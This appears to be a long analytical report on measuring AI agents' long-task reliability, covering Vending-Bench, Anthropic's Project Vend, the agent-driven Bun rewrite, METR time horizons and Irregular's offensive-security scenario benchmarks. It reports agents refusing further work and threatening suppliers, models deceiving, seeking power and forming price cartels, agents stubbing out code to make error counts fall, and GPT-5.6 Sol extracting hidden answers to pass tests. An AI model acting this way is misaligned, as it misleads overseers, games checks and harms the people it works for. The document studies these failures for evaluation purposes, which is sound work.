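*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI agents a simulated vending machine to run. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests agents by putting them in charge of businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for products, emails wholesalers, waits a few days for delivery, has the machine stocked, sets prices and collects the cash. A second agent stands in for the human worker who would stock the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from price, product choice, weather and day of the week.

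Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, and the model that lasted longest reached day 222.

The instructions give the agent a goal, and the agent decides the order of work. For memory, the agent has the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and three places to store notes. To check its results, it gets a report of sales and new emails every morning and can look up its stock and cash at any time.

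The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. The table shows six of the nine models and one human, who played for five hours. Each model had five runs, and the days are averages over those runs.

| Agent | Mean net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
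| Human | $844 | $844 | still selling on day 67 | not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but in one of its five runs it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash's mean of $572 came from a single good run, and its other four failed within a few days without a sale. There was only one human run, so the variation between people is unknown, although the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played.

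### How the runs collapsed

Most collapses began with the same small error. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and the agent treated the goods as delivered that morning, although they might arrive later that day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and the second agent reported that the goods weren't there. Waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock again in the afternoon would have solved the problem. Instead, the agents settled on another explanation and acted on it, often for the rest of the run.

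In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 days, the agent also got a rule wrong. It treated ten days without sales as failure, but the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as theft. It then refused to do any more work, with $476 still in its account. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After the same delivery mistake, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in words instead of making them.

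These agents received a clear error message at once, so they easily detected a failure, but they looked for its cause in the wrong place. Each message they then wrote about fraud or system failure stayed in the context, which may have made the next one more likely, as in self-conditioning. Backlund and Petersson didn't alter any histories, so their runs can't confirm this.

Recovery could be simple. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent announced that its business had failed and did nothing useful for more than 800 messages. Then it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, so it tried stocking it again, and the machine began to sell.

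Other runs declined more gradually. All the models shown in detail used their tools less over time, and o3-mini spent long stretches only skipping to the next day while the fee reduced its balance. Removing the fee didn't increase GPT-4o mini's sales, because the agent got stuck in loops of waiting. Even in Sonnet's most profitable run, the agent ordered new products when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage, so more and more of its money was tied up in stock. It also wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never read any of them.

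### Whether a full memory caused the collapses

Backlund and Petersson compared the day sales stopped with the day the memory filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing input length can't be the whole explanation.

The correlation is weak support for this because it depends heavily on one model. It rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory filled. Even that wouldn't show that a full memory causes collapse, because an agent that sends few messages per day takes more simulated days to fill its memory and also fits more days into a run of 2,000 messages.

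The order of events is better evidence. On average, Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory filled, while Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

Lost information could still have played a part, because a fact that matters on day 102 may have dropped out of the context window weeks earlier. But in the typical collapse, the agent only had to find out whether an order from that week had arrived, which required no information that old.

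### A simulated year with unreliable suppliers

The successor adds more problems outside the agent's control. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes runs that each cover a full simulated year, with adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the cash balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, but such an estimate doesn't require a human to have played a full year. The average also leaves out the spread between runs, which was the most useful finding of the original test.

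In another version, several agents run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That sum is not comparable with the $63,000 because the three models competed for customers.

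The agents could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. For a test of integration skills, it matters whether the agent forgot the agreement or chose to break it. The tester couldn't tell which from the prices alone and would have to check whether the agreement was still in the agent's context or notes when it lowered the price.

A model's final balance also depends on both its skill and what it is willing to do. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had used deception and sought power to win. Andon Labs found no such conduct by Opus 4.8, although it still sometimes joined price cartels. Part of the drop in profit may therefore come from better behaviour. Opus 4.8's caution about refunds similarly lowered its score on the MERIT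 benchmark.

*AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October that covers many vending sites, makes a similar criticism, that the final outcome reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A business decision affects stock and cash long after the agent makes it, so *AutoVend* tracks performance at each site over time, which should help a tester find when a decline began.

### Shops with real customers

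Anthropic tried the idea outside the simulation to learn how well a model can work for days or weeks without human intervention. Its *Project Vend* (2025) put a modified Claude, named Claudius, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, Claudius lost money over time. It once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

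Unlike simulated customers, who respond to prices according to a formula, these customers tried to find out what they could get away with. A discount looks harmless in the conversation where the agent grants it, because the customer is pleased and the shop makes a sale. The loss appears later in the accounts, and by then other customers may expect the same price. An agent that judges each conversation separately can therefore ruin the shop even if every customer is happy.

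According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, published in December 2025, although legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. Because the models and the tools both changed, the profit can't be credited to either alone. It does show that the losses of the first phase were not a fixed limit on agents of this kind.

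Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and six language models, but total sales were small, at just over $14,000 before costs. A real shop also can't start again from the same morning with the same customers, so it can't be rerun like the simulation, where five runs per model showed how much results varied.

Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. In a 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, its founders discussed a café in Sweden, problems with perishable goods, and Luna, a shop run by an AI agent with human employees and a three-year lease. A lease commits the agent to payments long after it has lost track of the original decision, and tomatoes ordered on Monday may be unsellable by Friday. In a talk that year, Petersson (2026) proposed turning the operating histories of such businesses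 into repeatable tests. An agent could then face the same difficult situation many times, though it would start from a state that another agent had produced.

### Eleven days of rewriting software

Software suits long projects because almost all of a project's state can be kept in files. In late 2025, Anthropic described a scaffold for long-running coding agents that relies on a progress file, a list of features and the version history, which records every saved change and lets anyone restore an earlier version. A new session can read what the last one did and what remains to be built. In 2026, Anthropic used agents working in parallel to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Compilers are unusually easy to check because many programs already exist to test them on.

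The best-documented case is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale.

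Sumner planned most of the sequence. He decided to translate everything at once and to stay as close as possible to the original code. He then divided the work into about 50 automated workflows, for tasks such as translating the files, fixing compiler errors and making the tests pass. Before the full run, he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.

The workflow used files as its memory. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the result into a guide that later agents had to follow. A second file listed how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. When the first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the workflow saved them to a file and divided them among 64 agents.

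One agent wrote each change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows, saw only the change, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. This is close to the remedy Tsui suggested. In one case, the reviewers found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million individual checks. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig version.

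The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the new code took about two days to write. None of it worked yet, so most of the 11 days went into finding and fixing faults. When the full test suite first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later that number had fallen to 23.

### Where the supervisor stepped in

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed the process when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code began setting aside and resetting one another's unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule that banned the commands responsible.

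Some agents later showed clear goal drift. Sumner had asked for all parts of the program to compile, so these agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and added long comments to explain the workarounds. The number of compiler errors fell, and the project appeared to be advancing while it moved away from a working program. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within hours.

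No single agent had to keep the project going for its full 11 days. Each agent received a file, a group of errors or a failing test, and the workflows, the saved files and Sumner joined these pieces together. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. This large saving of labour reflects the integration skills of the whole arrangement, including an expert who could recognise a suspicious comment.

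Ordinary products are starting to include some of that arrangement. Techno-Science's *GPT-6 Astra can now act directly on a computer* reports that during long coding projects GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across several context windows, including requirements, test results and the reasons for earlier failures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 6.2 percentage points over that model on the company's own test of long workflows from consulting, finance and design. Better scores on finished pieces of work are encouraging, but they are indirect evidence of how well an agent would handle a project in which it has to wait for replies and honour old commitments.

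### What tests and version history catch

Compiler errors and failing tests reveal failures that the agent might otherwise miss, and the version history makes most of them reversible. In the six-stage model, these tools raise *d* and *r*, the chances that the agent notices a failure and repairs it, while shared files raise *h*, the chance of a sound handoff. Agent B completed 30% of its projects. If good tools raised its *d* and *r* to 0.95 and its *h* to 0.99, it would complete 89% without getting better at any single step.

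Even Bun's tests missed some faults. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, all since fixed. In one case, an agent wrote 64 where the original used 2,048 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. Nobody had the job of following up, and no later phase did so. As a result, the program could track only about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

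Another fault came from an internal check that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust skips this kind of check in the released version of a program, and this one contained a command that the program needed. The development version therefore worked properly, and the fault appeared only in the version for users.

Bun's many users found such faults by running it and reporting what broke, so everyday use serves as a long test. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found signs that it already contained the new version of Bun. This supports Sumner's statement that the translation is in everyday use.

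An actor on a harmful pathway would seldom have this much help. Nobody has written a million checks for it in advance, and the actor may not learn whether a step worked until a later one fails. Some steps use up materials or time that the actor can't recover. Others involve people who may become suspicious, and the actor can't restore their trust the way a programmer restores an earlier version of the code. An agent would therefore have to supply more of its own *d* on such a pathway. The vending machine runs may be a better guide to its difficulties than the Bun translation, although the models in those runs are now very old.

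The difference is smaller for pathways that consist mostly of work on computers. A person can see whether a program runs, and can often practise on a copy before touching the real system. An evaluator could test how much agents depend on such help by repeating a software project with less of it. One version could show the agents test results only once a day, and another could prevent them from undoing saved changes. If the success rate hardly fell, the agents would be doing much of the checking themselves, and the project would be better evidence about pathways where nobody supplies the checks.

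## Long general-purpose tasks and what their failures show

The Bun translation shows what one group of agents and people did once, but nobody can repeat it with dozens of other models to find a success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run many models on the same harmless tasks, which take people from a second to more than a day. If joining steps takes much the same skill in every field, results like these could replace some tests in dangerous domains.

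### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. For example, picking out a certain type of file from a list takes a person three seconds, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

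Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted the tasks first. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, and the researchers estimated it for 21 tasks. Each agent then made about eight attempts at each task, and a program scored the results. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

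*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Success reaches 80% when *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*) = ln 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/*β*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. These figures are task lengths, not the time the agent spent working.

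The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A horizon therefore depends on both success at single steps and integration skills, so two agents can have the same horizon for different reasons.

Even METR's longest tasks are component tests in one respect. The researchers designed each one as a self-contained unit of work that needs little knowledge of any larger project, so the agent starts with prepared inputs and a stated goal. The time horizon therefore reflects an agent's ability to join steps within a task, but not its ability to join one task to another. Lee (2026) raises the same concern in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noting that tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks and that goals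 can change along the way.

In a small experiment on real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors without this context took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times, so an hour on METR's scale is closer to an hour of a newcomer's work than a maintainer's. An agent that carried state well through a long project would gradually become more like the maintainers, but it has no chance to do so in METR's tasks.

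### How an older and a newer model failed

Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, released in December 2024, and assigned each run to one category.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
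| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated actions fell from 12 of 31 failures to 2 of 32, which is unlikely to be chance. This is fairly good evidence that o1 was better at abandoning an approach that didn't work, which is the first step in replanning. The labels don't show that its new plans were good, and poor planning was slightly more common among its failures.

Early abandonment includes submitting an answer without checking it, often before looking at all the code or information provided. The agent may then have missed an error it could have repaired. Early abandonment accounted for half of o1's failures, but o1 also completed more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The table gives shares of each model's failures, not how often the model abandoned tasks early across all its runs.

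The researchers also changed the scaffold for o1 because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from its environment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the scaffold. Both models are now old, so the table is better evidence of how failures change than of how common they are today.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information that nobody had pointed out. To study this, they rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation was novel, whether a resource could run out and whether the environment changed on its own. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

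Agents did worse on messy tasks than their length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained. But agents improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

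METR's tasks cover only a narrow range of scores, with an average of 3.2 and none above 8, while the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The records project would probably score well above METR's average, because the sales staff keep adding customers, the licence ends on Friday and no program reports that the guess about status code H was wrong. A harmful pathway could have all these features and also punish a single mistake, which very few of METR's tasks do. Because the score adds up very different factors, it can't show how much of the loss comes from any one of them.

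### A constant rate of failure

The shape of the success curve might also provide evidence about recovery. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, the agent's 50% horizon is a half-life, so it has a 25% chance of completing a task twice that long.

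The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. This is the same formula for horizon length as in the running-sum experiment, with minutes in place of steps. Treating an hour of work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks also makes no difference, because the six success rates multiply to give the rate for the hour. If this held for a real project divided into steps, joining the steps would add no difficulty of its own.

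Ord read the good fit of a constant failure rate to METR's data as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The fit doesn't show that agents recover poorly, because a constant rate means only that unrepaired failures occur at a constant rate. Agent A in the six-stage model repairs 72% of its failed steps, and its success rate still falls by the same factor at every stage.

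The human data look different. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6%, but that halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of with every additional hour and a half.) They actually succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve combines people of different ability.

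Later results for agents also differ from the prediction. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The revised values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the table come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which dates them to March 2026.

| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
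|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any length | 0.322 times as long | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revised | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie on either side of the prediction, so small differences mean little. The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is much larger. If that model failed at a constant rate and had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, it would complete only 9% of tasks that take 290 minutes, instead of 50%. Noise alone could explain the gap only if one of the model's horizons were wrong by a factor of about 3.5, or both were wrong by smaller amounts in opposite directions.

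### What could make the 80% horizon so short

One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then. Ord came to accept this view in 2026, writing of AI agents that "their hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same ratio without any such decline. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its failure rate is constant within each task. It completes 80% of 27-minute tasks because it still finishes many of the hard ones. At 290 minutes, it fails almost all the hard tasks but completes most of the easy ones, for a success rate of 50% overall. These figures are close to those for Claude Opus 4.5.

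Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original essay. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that whenever METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the curve could have come either from tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks on which the failure rate rises. The ratio of 0.09 therefore can't show whether agents recover better or worse as they continue.

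There is good evidence that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40 after allowing for length. Zhao also cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs of a task in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets.

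Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily with length. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

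Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, one attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λ*t*), and two attempts both succeed with probability e^(−2λ*t*), the same as the probability of one success on a task twice as long. The two probabilities remain equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If two successes on a task are more common than one success on a task twice as long, the failure rate rises during a task.

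They were more common for the five frontier models in METR's older data, which counts against Ord's revised view. With the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's method also assumes that a longer task behaves like a shorter one that continues, and METR never runs the same task at two lengths. Experiments that vary the length of one task, such as the running sum, are better evidence on whether agents become less reliable as they work.

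### Too few long tasks, and too much cheating

METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure recent models precisely. It grew to 228 tasks, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five take people 16 hours or more. METR could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee gives an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

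A different problem arose with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports what this did to the 50% horizon:

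- 11.3 hours if every cheating attempt counts as a failure, which is METR's usual rule
- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

METR considers none of these figures robust. The rules for counting cheating also measure different things when the goal is to test integration skills. Counting cheating as failure treats a model that chose a forbidden shortcut like one that couldn't do the work, while counting it as success gives credit for long work the model never did. Finding an unplanned route can be useful on a harmful pathway, but there is no grading program there with a hidden answer to find. An evaluator would have to read the runs to see which skill each shortcut required.

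METR has since broadened its tests. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

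### From software to other domains

Success rates vary widely even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Task length may explain some of the difference, but the spread is still a reason not to use one time horizon for a whole field.

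In October, the same agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably around two to four hours or slightly less. That is far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. The models, tasks and standards of success all differ, so the comparison can't give a rate for converting one horizon to the other, but the shorter horizon on research tasks is consistent with METR's findings on messiness.

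Kwa and colleagues expect different horizons in mathematics, computational biology and law. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and developers can train models on the result. This evidence concerns overall success, so it doesn't show whether models that join steps well in one field also do so in others. It does show that a horizon measured on software tasks can't be assumed to apply to laboratory work.

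Part of the skill probably transfers. An agent that has stopped repeating failed commands across many kinds of software task is unlikely to start again because the subject is chemistry. A long horizon in software is therefore a reason not to assume that an agent will lose track of its task after a few dozen actions in other fields. It is better evidence of how an agent would perform on harmful pathways that are mostly computer work with clear feedback than on those where mistakes become apparent only days later. METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, and simulated network attacks directly test pathways that are mostly computer work.

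A short horizon offers limited reassurance. Kwa and colleagues put little effort into getting the best performance from most models, and they describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. A person could also join the steps that the agent can't.

An actor who can retry may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. But on many tasks in METR's data, an agent's attempts all succeeded or all failed. This suggests that a 50% horizon often means the agent completes about half the tasks of that length almost every time and the rest almost never. Retrying would then help little, and the actor's chances would depend on which kind of task the pathway resembled. An evaluator can find that out only by running that pathway several times.

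## The same models on single tasks and on full scenarios

The security company Irregular runs two kinds of cybersecurity test on the same models: isolated challenges and simulated attack scenarios with many stages. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about 80% of attempts at two of the three kinds of isolated challenge but completed none of the scenarios. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, completed scenarios 59% of the time on average. These tests resemble a harmful pathway much more closely than METR's general tasks do, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from being better at joining steps and how much from being better at the steps themselves.

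### Atomic tasks

Irregular calls its isolated challenges atomic tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes them as self-contained tests, written by experts, of a basic skill such as analysing a program or an encryption scheme. The agent succeeds by finding a hidden flag, as in a CTF. Recent reports use 22 challenges of medium and high difficulty in three fields:

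- Network attack simulation covers mapping a network and dealing with its protocols, firewalls and file servers.
- Vulnerability research and exploitation covers finding flaws in software or encryption and proving that an attacker could use them.
- Evasion covers avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools.

The name "atomic" is slightly misleading. The suite separates each task from the rest of an attack, but the hardest tasks still require an agent to chain several vulnerabilities together.

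### Scenarios built from attack trees

Irregular's scenario benchmark, CyScenarioBench, uses attack trees. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Each action in the tree is possible only once certain conditions hold.

A tree for the records project would start from the goal of a working new system. One branch would reload all the customers at once, and another would load the active customers first. Both would need a clean export and an account on the new system. The first would also need enough time to finish before the licence ends on Friday.

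To build a scenario, Irregular studies real incidents, extracts the attackers' decisions and the constraints they faced, and turns these into a tree. It then creates a new simulated organisation around the tree, with websites, internal documents and security tools that respond to the agent. Some scenarios include simulated employees, who differ in how alert they are to deception. The benchmark has three levels:

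| Level | What the agent has to do | What the test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Perform one action | A basic skill, without sequencing or adaptation |
| Path | Follow one branch through several steps | Planning, decisions and use of a long context |
| Campaign | Carry out a full attack with several possible routes | End-to-end success, adaptation and recovery |

Irregular also records how runs fail. In context drift, the agent gradually loses track of its goal or of facts it has established. It can take a wrong branch, such as starting a full reload that can't finish by Friday, or keep planning along a dead-end route. In an impossible state change, the agent acts as if something false were true, for example by loading records through an account it never obtained.

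A count of these failures would show which integration skills a model lacks. But Irregular's reports on individual models give only success rates and short descriptions, not such counts or separate scores for paths and campaigns. Irregular also acknowledges that its instruments for tracking lost state and accumulating errors are still coarse.

### Results from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

The table gives each model's average success rates on atomic tasks and scenarios, and the number of scenarios it completed at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Irregular published different figures for it in two reports.

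| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability research | Evasion | Scenarios completed | Average scenario success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | none | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | none | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra report | 94% | 85% | 51% | not given | 27% |
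| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model knew individual techniques but couldn't reliably order and adapt them over a long run, a problem Irregular calls the composition gap. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often found a plausible way into the network, then lost coherence between stages or failed to adapt when an earlier assumption proved wrong.

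Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 could chain vulnerabilities quickly but did worse in scenarios that required long stretches of coherent reasoning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved every atomic task, completed two more scenarios than GPT-5.4, and sometimes used specialised knowledge that most expert attackers lack.

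The later models also completed scenarios more consistently. With scenarios weighted equally, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about 24% of its attempts at the five scenarios it could complete. The corresponding figures are 41% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Astra.

### Similar task scores and different scenario results

The results for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 are some of the best evidence that atomic tasks don't measure everything a full scenario requires. The two models' atomic scores differ by at most five points, yet one completed no scenarios and the other completed five.

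OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had atomic scores of 100%, 80% and 53%, all higher than GPT-5.4's, but passed only one scenario. Ranking the two models by their atomic scores would have put them in the wrong order for scenarios.

Differences in how Irregular ran the tests could account for part of this. GPT-5.2-Codex's network attack score fell from 79% to 68% when Irregular retested it for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 12-point lead over GPT-5.4 on network attacks is only slightly larger than that 11-point drop. Irregular also used different scaffolds, running GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the two GPT-5.2 models in its own scaffold. It noted in December that GPT-5.2-Codex might do better on the scenarios with a different scaffold.

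GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 rank the other way round on OpenAI's own cyber range, a group of simulated networks in which the agent has to plan and complete an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.4 passed 11. OpenAI counts one success in 16 attempts as a pass, so a difference of one scenario means little. But a model that passed most of OpenAI's scenarios completed none of the other company's, so results on one set of scenarios can't be used to measure end-to-end ability in general.

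Open-weight models show a similar pattern, although Irregular gives no percentages for them on atomic tasks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular judges GLM-5.2's technical depth on bounded tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three did better on scenarios. GLM-5.2 completed none, often finishing the early stages but failing to carry its progress into the rest of the attack.

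Irregular attributes this mainly to weak execution over long chains of dependent steps. But it also found GLM-5.2 less reliable overall, and slightly lower reliability at each step would add up over a long scenario. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model with a confirmed scenario success. Irregular credits the model with keeping track of the attack and recovering from failed approaches. Kimi K3 also solved several difficult atomic tasks, so being better at joining steps was probably not its only advantage over GLM-5.2.

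### What the gain from Sol to Astra isolates

The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks like a clear case of a model getting better at joining steps. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average scenario success rises from 27% to 59%. Success on single tasks rises less, from 94% to 100% in network attack, 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and 51% to 52% in evasion.

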